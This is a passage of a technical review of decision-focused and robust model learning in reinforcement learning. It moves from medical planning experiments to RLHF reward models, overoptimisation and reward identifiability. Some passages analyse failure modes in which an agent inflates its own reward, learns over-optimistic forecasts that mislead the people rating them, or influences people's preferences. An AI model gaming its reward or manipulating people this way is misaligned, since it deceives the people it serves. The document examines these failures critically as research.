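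In practice, the learner picks an evenly spaced grid of weights. At each training step, it plans separately for every weight, computes the true value of each plan and finds the gradient of that value by implicit differentiation. It then averages the gradients and adds the gradient for the training goal, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$. A very large $\lambda$ gives ordinary decision-focused learning, while $\lambda = 0$ treats the training goal like any other. The plans are independent, so the learner can compute them in parallel.

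### A theorem with a very loose comparison

For the robust model, Sharma and colleagues prove the same kind of bound as Nikishin and colleagues: its values under $R_w$ are off by at most $\epsilon_w/(1-\gamma)$, where $\epsilon_w$ is the largest error in its Bellman update under that reward. An ordinary decision-focused model has this guarantee under its training reward. For every other reward, if rewards lie between 0 and $r_{\max}$, the theorem gives it only

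$$\frac{\gamma\, r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Sharma and colleagues conclude that the robust model has the tighter guarantee when the goal changes. However, the second bound holds for any transition model. At $\gamma = 0.9$, it allows an error of $90\,r_{\max}$, although no policy can have a value above $10\,r_{\max}$.

The proof of the first bound doesn't depend on how the model was trained, so the bound also applies to the ordinary model if we measure $\epsilon_w$ under the new reward. The theorem therefore doesn't show that robust training reduces the error. That depends on whether training reduces $\epsilon_w$ for each goal, and $\epsilon_w$ can be large for some goals even if its average is low.

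A simulation with 20 states and two actions gives some evidence that robust training can reduce error when the goal changes. The training weight was 0.2, and later weights could be anywhere from 0 to 1. For weights above 0.8, the robust model's error bound was lower than the ordinary model's actual error.

### Tumours, cliffs and an underpowered car

An early version of the paper, *Robust Decision-Focused Learning for Reward Transfer* (Sharma, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2023), gives the numerical results for three simulated tasks. Besides the plane with the cliff, they are:

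- **Cancer.** A planner decides when to give a chemotherapy drug. One basis reward is for shrinking the tumour, and the other is a penalty for a high concentration of the drug. The true dynamics are a system of differential equations, but the model is linear.
- **Mountain car.** A car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. One basis reward penalises time and the other penalises acceleration. The model divides the car's positions and speeds into a 15-by-15 grid.

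The table shows the return under the training goal and the average return over the range of goals. Returns are comparable only within a row, because changing the weights also changes the scale of the rewards.

| Task | Goal | Maximum likelihood | Decision-focused | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plane with cliff | Training | 50.0 | 51.0 | 50.0 |
| | Range | 224.8 | −11.0 | 225.2 |
| Cancer, more weight on tumour | Training | −12.2 | 12.4 | 11.0 |
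| | Range | −11.7 | 8.0 | 10.1 |
| Cancer, more weight on side effects | Training | −55.4 | −6.4 | −5.4 |
| | Range | −50.6 | −6.9 | −5.2 |
| Mountain car | Training | −140.5 | −144.8 | −140.6 |
| | Range | −155.4 | −158.3 | −144.0 |

The robust model has the highest average in every case. On the plane with the cliff, it hardly improves on maximum likelihood, because its step length of 3.5 leads to nearly the same choices as maximum likelihood's 3.25. The cancer results are stronger evidence for the method, because maximum likelihood does very badly there even under the training goal. Fitting the data would therefore not have been a safe way to prepare for new goals.

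In the first cancer setting, the robust model's return under the training goal is 11.0, compared with 12.4 for the ordinary model. This loss may be avoidable. In later experiments, Sharma and colleagues required the robust model to match the ordinary model's return under the training goal, and its average return over the other goals was still higher than the ordinary model's.

The mountain car result is harder to interpret because the decision-focused model did worse than maximum likelihood even under its own training goal. This suggests that its training got stuck at a poor solution, so some of the robust model's advantage may come from better optimisation rather than from preparing for other goals.

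All the averages for these tasks are over goals within the robust model's training range. They show that one simple model can work across a known range of goals, which is a weaker result than showing that it works for an unanticipated goal.

### How the robust cancer model differs

In the later version of the cancer test, plans from the robust model reduced the tumour's diameter by about 35% for simulated patients who could tolerate only four to six doses, compared with 20% for plans from the ordinary decision-focused model. For patients who could tolerate many doses, both models' plans reduced it by about 50%.

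The robust model also predicted the next state more accurately than the ordinary one, though less accurately than the model that Sharma and colleagues fitted by maximum likelihood. The table gives the root-mean-square errors.

| Predicted quantity | Maximum likelihood | Decision-focused | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug concentration | 0.142 | 3.936 | 1.699 |
| Proliferative tissue | 0.873 | 3.476 | 2.358 |
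| Quiescent tissue | 6.804 | 7.527 | 7.412 |
| Damaged quiescent cells | 5.193 | 5.917 | 5.298 |

This fits the pattern on the road, where a wider range of goals left less room for error. But the robust model still succeeds partly because it overestimates the drug's concentration late in treatment or when the patient already has a lot of the drug in the body. A planner penalised for high concentrations therefore doses more cautiously. The ordinary model has the opposite bias with respect to time, which leads to more aggressive dosing. A clinician who read either model as a description of the drug would be misled.

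### Patients with low blood pressure

The last experiment used records of 5,939 intensive-care stays by patients with low blood pressure. The model had 24 states, defined by blood pressure, kidney function, oxygen level and consciousness. Each action specified whether to give fluids and whether to give a drug that raises blood pressure.

The training goal included only blood pressure and kidney function. Later goals gave some weight to oxygen and consciousness, which matter more for a patient in a coma. The decision-focused model's estimated return dropped sharply as the goal moved away from the training goal. The maximum likelihood model was less sensitive to the change but had a low return overall, and the robust model did best across the range of goals.

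Sharma and colleagues plot these returns but do not tabulate them. As in Wang and colleagues' tests, scoring by off-policy estimates may favour the methods that trained on such estimates. This is less likely to explain the robust model's advantage over the ordinary one, because both were trained on them.

Keeping a likelihood term, as Futoma and colleagues did, can also help a model serve a new goal. Sharma and colleagues object that such a term may use up a simple model's limited capacity on dynamics that don't matter for any of the intended goals.

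### What the learner must know in advance

The method needs a list of basis rewards and a range for their weights. Sharma and colleagues argue that a doctor can often say which trade-offs between tumour size and side effects are reasonable, even if she can't say how common each one is. They therefore treat all weights in the range as equally likely. If the list leaves out something patients care about, such as time spent in hospital, training does nothing to make the model reliable about it.

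Each combination of weights on the list needs its own plan at every training step, so a long list takes a lot of computation and would require sampling. If the weights are multiples of one tenth and sum to one, there are 11 combinations for two basis rewards and 1,001 for five. Planning took under a second in the cancer test because the model was linear, but it took hours with a neural network planner.

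The learner must also be able to score plans for goals that nobody has pursued yet. In the paper's problem statement, the learner has unlimited access to an accurate simulator, but only during training. The intensive-care experiment had no simulator, but its rewards depended only on measurements in the records, so the researchers could recalculate the rewards of old treatments under any weights and use importance sampling as before. This doesn't work if the records omit something the new goal depends on.

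If a learner keeps its simulator or records, it is simpler to train a new decision-focused model whenever the goal changes. Sharma and colleagues use such a model as a benchmark for the best a simple model could do. Robust training is most useful when retraining is impossible or too slow, or when people want to inspect a single model.

Another option is to use *successor features*, which store how often each of several policies leads to the outcomes people care about. Sharma and colleagues describe them as complementary to their method. Value is linear in these expected outcomes, as it is in visit counts, so an agent can score the stored policies under new weights without simulating them again. But it can't find a better policy this way if none of the stored ones suits the new goal.

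### When the goal is a guess about a person

An agent that acts for people seldom knows their reward function exactly. It may serve several people who want different things, or one person whose wishes change. If it uses its best guess at the reward function to train its model of the environment, the guess affects which errors the model makes, and correcting the guess later does not remove those errors.

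Suppose a tuberculosis programme first aims to maximise the number of doses taken, then decides that long gaps in treatment are worse than scattered missed days. A model trained for the first goal may poorly predict which patients will stop treatment for weeks at a time. The health worker would then plan for the new goal with a model unsuited to it. A two-stage model also has errors, but they do not depend on the programme's original goal.

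The distortion can also affect how people choose their goals. A patient deciding how much tumour shrinkage is worth the side effects needs to know what each treatment would do. In the cancer test, the decision-focused model's error in predicting drug concentration was 28 times that of maximum likelihood, and the robust model's was 12 times. An agent that showed the patient these forecasts could distort the preferences it was trying to serve. A separate, accurately fitted model would be safer for giving patients forecasts.

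The same problem occurs in reverse when an agent learns the reward function instead of the environment. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves, for a wide class of models of behaviour, that a reward function learned in one environment may give the wrong optimal policies in another.

Some newer work learns the environment from people's behaviour. In *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning*, Benac, Sharma and colleagues estimate transition probabilities from the choices of near-optimal experts and test the method on data from intensive-care patients with low blood pressure. An expert's choice of treatment is evidence about the treatment's effects only if the learner knows the expert's goal. If the learner is wrong about that goal, the error can pass into the transition model, even though the learner never trained the model on the value of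 its own plans.

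## Can the same loss train a model of what a person wants?

The loss can't be used directly, because it scores a plan with the true reward function, which is what the agent is trying to learn. But the motive for decision-focused learning still applies, because a model of what a person wants can fit nearly all the data and yet lead to a plan that the person dislikes.

### Accurate on the data, wrong about the best plan

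People seldom write down their reward functions, so an agent has to infer them from ratings or choices. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a common way of training language models, is a form of two-stage learning. First, people compare pairs of answers, and a *reward model* learns to predict which answer they prefer. The language model then learns to produce answers with a high predicted reward.

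Reward models usually assume that a person prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ with probability $\sigma(r(a) - r(b))$, where $r$ is the reward and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function that softened the choice on the ten-step road. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, study this model when the reward is a weighted sum of known features. They prove that the maximum likelihood estimate converges to the true reward if we measure the error on the kinds of pairs that people compared. They also construct a problem with four actions in which choosing the action with the highest estimated reward has an expected regret of at least 0.1, however many comparisons there are.

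A simpler example shows how this can happen. Suppose that option A is worth 1 to someone and options B and C are worth 0. The records contain 999 comparisons of A with B and one of A with C, which C wins with probability $\sigma(-1) = 0.27$. If C wins, maximum likelihood gives it the highest reward that the model allows, and the agent picks C. The expected regret is therefore at least 0.27. A million more comparisons of A with B would bring the average prediction error on the records close to zero, but would not reduce the regret.

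Zhu and colleagues' remedy is *pessimism*. For each policy, the agent calculates the lowest value consistent with the data, then picks the policy with the highest such value. The regret then shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ comparisons, provided the comparisons cover the features of the best policy's behavior. In the example, the agent would choose A because it is uncertain about C.

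More comparisons of A with C would also solve the problem, because the model can represent the true reward. If a model can't represent the true reward, even unlimited data may not help. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) points out that the reward model learns from answers that the language model gave before reinforcement learning. As training changes the language model's answers, the reward model that best fits the old answers is generally no longer the one that best fits the new ones.

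For example, suppose an answer of $x$ pages is worth $4x - x^2$ to a reader, so two pages are ideal. A developer has unlimited ratings of answers up to one page long and fits a straight line to them. The line has a slope of 3 and a typical error of only 0.07, on ratings that run from 0 to 3. A language model that maximizes the line's predicted rating and can write up to five pages will write five. This is worth −5 to the reader, whereas two pages would have been worth 4.

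This is a case of *overoptimisation*, in which the predicted reward keeps rising while the quality that people see stagnates or falls. Ackermann and colleagues cite several earlier papers, including one by Fluri and colleagues, that attribute it to a shift in the data. To correct for the shift, Ackermann and colleagues give more weight to old comparisons between answers that the current policy is likely to produce. This improved results on a summarisation task and a chatbot task, but they do not claim that it always leads to the best policy. It would not do so in the page example, because a line fitted only to answers close to one page long still slopes upwards.

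### The yardstick is missing

Computing regret requires the true reward function. In every earlier application, the learner had this function or a record of its values:

| Problem | What the learner must predict | What scores the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis visits | Patients' behaviour | Recorded days of medicine |
| Grid with hidden cliffs | Rewards of the cells in a new grid | Recorded rewards in the training grids |
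| Security game | The attacker's values | The defender's own payoffs |
| Acting for a person | The person's reward function | The same reward function |

The grid's rewards are unknown only in the test grids, although having unknown rewards makes it look most like the last case. Wang and colleagues use recorded rewards to score plans for the training grids, and Zhao and colleagues give the learner the full reward function of every training MDP.

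In the security game, the learner has to work out what another agent wants. Perrault and colleagues can still score a defence because every training and test game comes with the defender's payoffs. The poacher's values matter only for predicting where he will set his snares. If the rangers' job were to satisfy the poacher, they would also need his values to judge whether they had succeeded.

The same gap appears in the theory of RLHF. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, study a policy that starts from a reference policy and multiplies the probability of each answer $x$ by $e^{r(x)/\beta}$. A low $\beta$ concentrates the policy on answers with a high predicted reward. A small average error under the reference policy therefore doesn't guarantee a good policy. The ideal loss would weight each squared error by how much the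 best version of this policy favours the answer:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{r^*(x)/\beta}\,\big(y - \hat r(x)\big)^2\right],$$

where $r^*$ is the true reward, $\hat r$ is the prediction and $y$ is a noisy rating. At $\beta = 0.5$, an error on an answer worth 2 counts 55 times as much as the same error on an answer worth 0.

The weights contain $r^*$, which nobody knows, so Higuchi and colleagues replace it with the rating $y$ or with an earlier estimate of the reward. Using the rating is harmless if the noise is the same for every answer, as their theory assumes, because it then raises every prediction by the same amount. It can distort the policy if people rate some answers less consistently than others. Suppose rating errors are spread evenly between −1 and 1 for one answer and between −0.5 and 0.5 for another. At $\beta = 0.5$, a flexible model would overestimate the first answer by 0.54 and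 the second by 0.16, so the policy would favour the first. If the weights use an earlier estimate of the reward instead, errors in that estimate affect which new errors training corrects. Higuchi and colleagues suggest this as one cause of overoptimisation.

The lack of a true reward is a problem of principle, since no better planner or gradient can supply one. A defender of the approach can reply that the learner needs the true reward only during training. A company could ask a thousand people to rate the outcomes of many plans, train a model to predict ratings from facts about each person, and then use it to act for new people who have rated nothing. This has the same structure as the grid problem, and the learner could compute a decision loss for the thousand. The method works to the extent that ratings measure what people want, and the same is true of any other substitute for the true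 reward.

### When the learned reward scores its own plan

The ten-step road shows how scoring each plan with the predicted reward goes wrong when the true reward is unavailable. Suppose an agent now chooses for the traveller between the road and a night at an inn. It knows the chance of success on the road and the reward for arriving, so it correctly values the road at 0.484, but it has to guess what the night at the inn is worth to her.

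| Guess for the inn | Agent's choice | Score under the guess | True value if the inn is worth 0.40 | True value if the inn is worth 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | road | 0.484 | 0.484 | 0.484 |
| 0.55 | inn | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | inn | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The score under the guess is the larger of 0.484 and the guess itself. A guess of 0.55 therefore scores higher than a guess of 0.40, whatever the traveller wants, and a guess of 0.90 scores higher still. Training on this score would raise the guess without limit.

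Switching from value to regret removes the inflation but provides no training signal. The agent always picks the best plan under its own guess, so its regret under that guess is zero for every guess.

Another possible fix is to limit the size of the rewards. Suppose the agent must also guess the value of completing the road, and its guesses for the inn and the road must add up to 1. The score is then highest when the agent assigns 1 to the inn and 0 to the road, because the inn is certain and the road usually fails. Training therefore favours the belief that the traveller wants whatever is easiest to provide. That would be a bad property in an agent that acts for people, and more data or a larger network would not remove it, because it comes from the score itself.

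When only the transition model is unknown, recorded outcomes prevent this kind of inflation because they show whether a traveller arrived. However, they don't show how much a night at the inn was worth to her.

Adding the likelihood of the traveller's choices to the loss limits the damage from self-scoring, because a guess of 0.90 will fit badly when she often takes the road. But only the likelihood term helps find the right guess, while the self-scored term pulls the guess away from what her choices support. It is therefore better to leave out the self-scored term, even when the loss includes a prediction term.

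### A gradient of unknown sign

The flat stretches of the decision loss are also a problem here. Every guess for the inn below 0.484 leads to the road, so the gradient there is zero.

This difficulty is technical, and Wang and colleagues avoided it on the grid by using smooth policies. Zhao and colleagues note that the other common remedy, adding a quadratic term to the planner's objective, distorts the optimal plan and slows each training step. These drawbacks don't justify abandoning the approach.

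The remedies don't supply the true reward, however. Suppose that the agent guesses 0.45 for the inn and softens its choice at a temperature of 0.05. It then chooses the inn with probability $P = 0.34$. If the inn is really worth $b$, the gradient of the true value with respect to the guess is

$$(b - 0.484) \times \frac{P(1-P)}{0.05} = 4.46\,(b - 0.484).$$

Softening makes one factor of the gradient 4.46 instead of zero, but the other factor depends on what the traveller wants. If the inn is worth 0.40 to her, the gradient is −0.37 and training should lower the guess, while if it is worth 0.60, the gradient is 0.52 and training should raise it. An engineer who doesn't know what she wants therefore can't tell which way to adjust the model, even though the loss is no longer flat. The surrogate loss of Elmachtoub and Grigas has the same limitation, since its gradient also contains the true cost.

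### Different rewards, same plan

Even a perfect decision loss would not identify a person's reward function, because different reward functions can have the same optimal policies in a given environment. These *policy-equivalent rewards* all give zero regret there.

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is the simplest case. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) describe a much larger family in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. We can choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a *potential*, and add to each reward the discounted change in potential:

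$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

This is *potential shaping*. If the potential is zero when the process ends, the added terms along any trajectory cancel, leaving $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's value from that state changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays best. The paper also proves that no other kind of change, apart from positive scaling, preserves the optimal policies in general.

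On the ten-step road, where $\gamma = 1$, let $\Phi$ be one tenth of the number of steps completed, and zero once the journey ends. The traveller's reward of 1 for arriving then becomes a reward of 0.1 for each completed step, and she loses all the reward she has collected if she fails. Completing the road still brings a total of 1, and failing after six steps still brings $0.6 - 0.6 = 0$, so the value of the road is still 0.484.

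The added reward has to be subtracted again later. Otherwise, the road would appear to be worth 0.686, and the agent would take it even if the inn were worth 0.60. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known "bugs" in reward design to added rewards that do not come from a potential.

Potential shaping preserves the optimal policy in any environment with the same discount factor. This guarantee can fail when the learned reward also depends on the old environment's probabilities. Suppose the learned reward is 0.484 for setting out and zero afterwards. This is also a shaped version of the true reward, but each term is averaged over the possible outcomes of a step on the original road, where steps succeed 93% of the time. The table compares the three reward functions on that road and on a worse one, where steps succeed 90% of the time. The inn is worth 0.40.

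| Reward function | Road at 0.93 | Choice | Road at 0.90 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for arriving (true) | 0.484 | road | 0.349 | inn |
| 0.1 per step, repaid on failure | 0.484 | road | 0.349 | inn |
| 0.484 for setting out | 0.484 | road | 0.484 | road |

On the original road, the three have identical values, so no decision loss could distinguish them. On the worse road, following the third leads the traveller to make a journey worth 0.051 less to her than the inn.

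Suppose that an action succeeds half the time. A reward of 1 for success then has the same average as a reward of 1 for failure, so a learner that knows only the average reward of each action can't tell them apart. If the action later succeeds 90% of the time, the first reward function values it at 0.9 and the second at 0.1. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that, wherever the transition probabilities change, a reward function that was equivalent in the old environment can assign any average reward in the new one. The theorem requires rewards that can depend on the next state. If they depend only on the state and action, this particular ambiguity disappears, although potential shaping can still cause problems, as the third reward function in the table shows.

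They also work out how much different kinds of data reveal about the reward function. The results assume that the data is unlimited and comes from one known environment, and that any noise in the choices follows a known formula.

| Data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps exactly those actions optimal |
| Noisy choices of actions | Potential shaping, and shifts of reward between possible next states that keep the average the same |
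| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with equal potential at every starting state, and rewards that no trajectory can reach |
| Noisy comparisons of any parts of trajectories | Only the rewards of impossible transitions |

Noisy comparisons reveal more than perfectly consistent ones. A person who always picks the better outcome shows only the order of the outcomes, while the frequency of mistakes also shows how close they are in value. In the road example, a perfectly consistent traveller might rank arriving first, the inn second and failing last. The agent still wouldn't know whether to take the road, because that ranking holds whether the inn is worth 0.40 or 0.60.

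Skalse and colleagues conclude that the ambiguity of most data sources is harmless if the agent only needs an optimal policy for the same environment. When the environment changes, the ambiguity is a problem in principle, and it affects two-stage learning too. Decision-focused learning can make it worse by discarding information. For instance, the traveller might say that she would rather complete the road than fail halfway, which rules out the third reward function, under which she wouldn't care. A prediction loss would use that comparison, but a decision loss on the original road would ignore it.

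The defender's best answer is to train in several environments. If the training set included both roads, the third reward function would have a regret of 0.051 on the second road, and training could reject it. Skalse and colleagues also recommend combining environments, or combining kinds of data that leave different aspects of the reward function undetermined. Like training for a range of goals, this prepares the learner only for the kinds of change that the training covers.

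### Choices depend on mistakes as well as wishes

The learner can observe the events that a transition model predicts, but it can't observe a person's reward function directly, so it must also assume something about how her wishes lead to choices. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes the data as $f(R^*)$, where $R^*$ is the true reward function and $f$ is the process assumed to turn it into behaviour. With unlimited data, the learner finds some reward function that would produce the same behaviour under $f$. If the person actually makes decisions differently, the learner can fit the data perfectly and still be wrong about what she wants.

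Suppose that the traveller chooses between the original road and the inn many times, and picks the inn on 70% of occasions. The learner assumes that she chooses like the softened planner, at a temperature of 0.05. Her choices then imply that the inn seems better to her by $0.05 \times \ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.042$. What the inn is worth depends on what she believes about the road:

| Her belief about each step | What the road seems worth to her | Implied worth of the inn | Best plan for her |
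|---|---|---|---|
| 93% chance of success (correct) | 0.484 | 0.526 | inn |
| 90% chance of success | 0.349 | 0.391 | road |

The two explanations fit her choices equally well but lead to opposite plans. If she is wrong about the road and the agent assumes she is right, it will book the inn and she will lose 0.093. If she is right and the agent assumes she is wrong, it will take the road and she will lose 0.042.

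People may also judge the same event by different standards. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) compares reward functions learned from the same human preferences under two models. In the "partial return" model, people compare the rewards collected in each clip of behaviour. In the "regret" model, they compare how far each clip departs from the best behaviour. Suppose the inn is worth 0.40 and the traveller prefers a clip of nine successful steps to one of a night at the inn. The nine steps have earned nothing yet, so under the partial return model her preference looks like a mistake or evidence that she enjoys walking. Under the regret model her preference makes sense, because taking the road is the right choice and staying at the inn gives up 0.084.

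Perrault and colleagues made a similar assumption in game-focused learning when they used a formula for how guards deter poachers. But rangers could test a defence by counting the animals they lose, without a theory of how poachers think. An agent that serves a person has no such independent check if it interprets her choices in the same way both to learn what she wants and to judge its success.

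So a learner that relies only on choices in one situation can't avoid this difficulty, even in principle. A defender can reply that new situations often distinguish the explanations. If the agent tells the traveller that each step succeeds 93% of the time and she believes it, she should choose the road 87% of the time if her earlier belief was mistaken, and 30% of the time if it was already correct. Such tests can rule out particular mistakes, but they can't cover every way a person might misjudge her own interests. The title of the 2025 paper suggests another response, which is to influence people so that their choices fit the model. This is safer if it changes only how they express their preferences, because changing what they want would defeat the purpose.

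Two-stage learning depends on the same assumptions about human error, so these assumptions are no reason to prefer it to decision-focused learning. But they do remove one of the main advantages of decision-focused learning. When the model of the environment is misspecified, training on true value can move the errors to places where they don't harm the plan. If the model of human choice is wrong, the score contains the same error, so the score can't be used to identify which plans the error harms.

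## Which parts of the method still help in learning human rewards?

A planner can still help an agent explain a person's choices, learn from people's opinions of its plans, decide which questions to ask, and work with a partner on a shared task. Each use needs a substitute for the true reward function, which the agent doesn't have when it is trying to learn what a person wants.

| Use of the planner | Substitute for the true reward | Main cost |
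|---|---|---|
| Explaining a person's choices | Her recorded choices | Assumptions about how people choose |
| Letting people judge plans | Their ratings | Many ratings, and plans that only look good |
| Minimising expected regret | A probability distribution over reward functions | A plan for each reward function, and reliable probabilities |
| Predicting a partner's behaviour | The known reward of the shared task | Data on how people react to the agent |

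### Explaining choices with a planner

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from behaviour. The maximum-likelihood version looks for the reward function whose softened optimal policy gives the highest probability to the person's recorded choices. Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, write this as

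$$\max_\theta\; L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big],$$

where $\pi_E$ is the person's policy and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy that maximises the reward $r_\theta$ plus a bonus for randomness. The gradient is

$$\nabla L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

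Training therefore raises the reward of whatever the person does more often than the policy does and lowers the reward of whatever she does less often.

The formula doesn't contain the derivative of the policy, which was the difficult term in decision-focused learning. For this kind of planner, $\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the value of the action minus the value of the state. Adding these differences along a trajectory cancels most of the values, leaving the rewards minus the value of the starting state. A small change in the policy doesn't affect the starting state's value, because the policy is already optimal for $r_\theta$.

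On the ten-step road, suppose again that the traveller picks the inn 70% of the time. If the learner guesses that the inn is worth 0.45, a planner with a temperature of 0.05 picks it 33.6% of the time. The gradient is $(0.700 - 0.336)/0.05 = 7.3$, so the learner raises the guess until it reaches 0.526. The learner can work out from the traveller's choices whether to raise or lower the guess, which it could not do from the decision loss.

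The loss is still predictive, as in learning payoffs from play, so planning with the inferred reward is two-stage learning. Learning the reward also requires a lot of planning, because each new guess at the reward has a new optimal policy. Zeng and colleagues reduce this work by alternating one improvement to the policy with one update to the reward, using one recorded and one simulated trajectory. They prove that the number of updates needed to get within $\epsilon$ of a stationary point grows in proportion to $1/\epsilon^2$. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, every stationary point is a global optimum. They report better results than earlier methods on simulated robots, including when they used the learned reward in a changed environment.

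Other gradient methods do compute the policy's derivative, which *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2012) describes as one of their most computationally demanding steps. The paper proposes an approximation that takes less computation, based on the fact that a small change in the rewards leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The gradient of regret is zero for the same reason.

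Fitting choices also gives a limited guarantee about decisions. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the gradient is zero if the policy's expected features match the person's. *MEReQ* (2024) points out that the policy then performs as well as she does, whatever her true weights are. But the guarantee covers the softened policy that copies her, not the best plan for the inferred reward. The table shows the difference when she picks the inn 70% of the time and the agent assumes she understands the road.

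| Traveller's belief about the road | True worth of the inn | Value of copying her | Value of always choosing the inn | Best possible value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.526 | 0.513 | 0.526 | 0.526 |
| Too pessimistic (90% per step) | 0.391 | 0.419 | 0.391 | 0.484 |

Copying loses a little when the agent's assumption is right but limits the loss when the assumption is wrong. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* makes the related point that a learner that only has to imitate someone doesn't need to find that person's real preferences.

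An agent that wants to improve on her choices depends more heavily on its model of how she makes them. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) concludes that a very mild error in this model can cause a very large error in the inferred reward. For example, if the traveller believes that each step succeeds 92% of the time instead of 93%, her choices imply that the inn is worth 0.477 instead of 0.526. This difference is enough to change the best plan, although she would lose only 0.007 by choosing the wrong one.

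### Asking people to judge the plans

An agent can also try its plans and ask people to rate the results. The ratings are direct samples of decision quality, so the agent doesn't need to infer a reward function first. In the road example, the gradient of the softened planner's true value was $4.46\,(b - 0.484)$, where $b$ is the unknown worth of the inn. If the traveller rates both options, the difference between the average ratings estimates $b - 0.484$, including its sign.

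This can take many ratings. Suppose the traveller rates outcomes perfectly, giving 1 for arriving, 0 for failing and 0.40 for a night at the inn. The road's outcome is still partly luck, so the agent would need about 140 journeys before the true difference of 0.084 was twice the standard error. Inconsistent ratings would increase that number, and a new plan would need new ratings.

If the traveller rated the road before setting out, luck would not affect her rating, but she would be judging how good the plan looks. If the agent tells her that each step succeeds 96% of the time, the road will seem worth 0.665, and she will prefer it even to an inn worth 0.60. An agent that trained its forecasts on such ratings would learn to make more optimistic forecasts. The same inflation occurs when a learned reward is used to score its own plan, except that here it works by misleading a person.

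Ratings of outcomes are safer, but they can miss harm that appears later or that the person never notices. A mother in the ARMMAN programme might enjoy a call that doesn't improve her health, so a rating taken straight after the call would be a poor measure of its benefit.

The expense also affects research. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) call human evaluation expensive and, like several earlier studies, simulate people's preferences with a reward model. Such experiments can compare training methods, but they can't show whether people would like the resulting answers.

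### Does an accurate reward model train a good policy?

In RLHF, a reward model scores the language model's answers so that people don't have to rate every one. Developers often evaluate the reward model by its *accuracy*, the share of held-out comparisons that it ranks correctly. This predictive test would be enough if accuracy predicted the quality of the language model trained with the reward model.

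Accuracy is most informative when the reward model only has to pick from a list. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested 113 reward models on choosing the one correct answer out of four. They also had each model choose the best of 16 answers on tasks such as mathematics and coding. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.87.

Accuracy was a weaker predictor of results when Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models for reinforcement learning. Low accuracy somewhat predicted poor results, but reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good language models. Some top-scoring reward models did badly because they came from a different base model than the language model being trained.

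Razin and colleagues explain one way an accurate reward model can fail. Suppose a language model gives two answers equally often. A reward model that scores the better one 0.51 and the worse one 0.50 ranks them correctly, but its training signal is only one fiftieth as strong as that of a model that scores them 0.75 and 0.25. *Reward variance* measures how widely the scores differ across the answers the language model tends to give. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a fixed improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance raised to the power −1/3. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. Low reward variance makes the loss flat, which was also a problem for decision-focused learning.

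To test this, they used several reward models to train a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They adjusted all the reward models to the same scale, so that no model had higher variance just because its scores were multiplied by a larger number. The table shows three of these models and the simulated true reward.

| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the language model's own answers | Accuracy on answers in the dataset |
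|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the language model's own answers | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| Learned from answers in the dataset | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| Perfect ranking with compressed scores | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Simulated true reward | 0.256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The reward model that ranked answers perfectly but compressed their scores improved the language model much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In roughly the first two passes through the data, training on a learned reward even worked better than training on the true one. But with longer training on a learned reward, the true quality of the language model's answers levelled off sooner and sometimes fell, so accuracy mattered more.

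After one pass, the improvement in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own answers, and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. The negative correlations don't show that accuracy is harmful. Razin and colleagues point out that their set of models included one built to be perfectly accurate with low variance, and that other sets can give different results. The reported rank correlations are also consistent with a sample of only six reward models, for which a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level.

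Which reward model worked best also depended on the language model being trained. In a follow-up, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show why the same error can be harmful in one case and useful in another. Suppose that the best answer is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the others −1. The language model initially gives the best answer 1% of the time and the mediocre one 30% of the time, so its average reward is −0.44. In their simplest setting, training increases the score that determines an answer's probability at a rate of

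$$\pi(y)\,\big[r(y) - \bar r\,\big],$$

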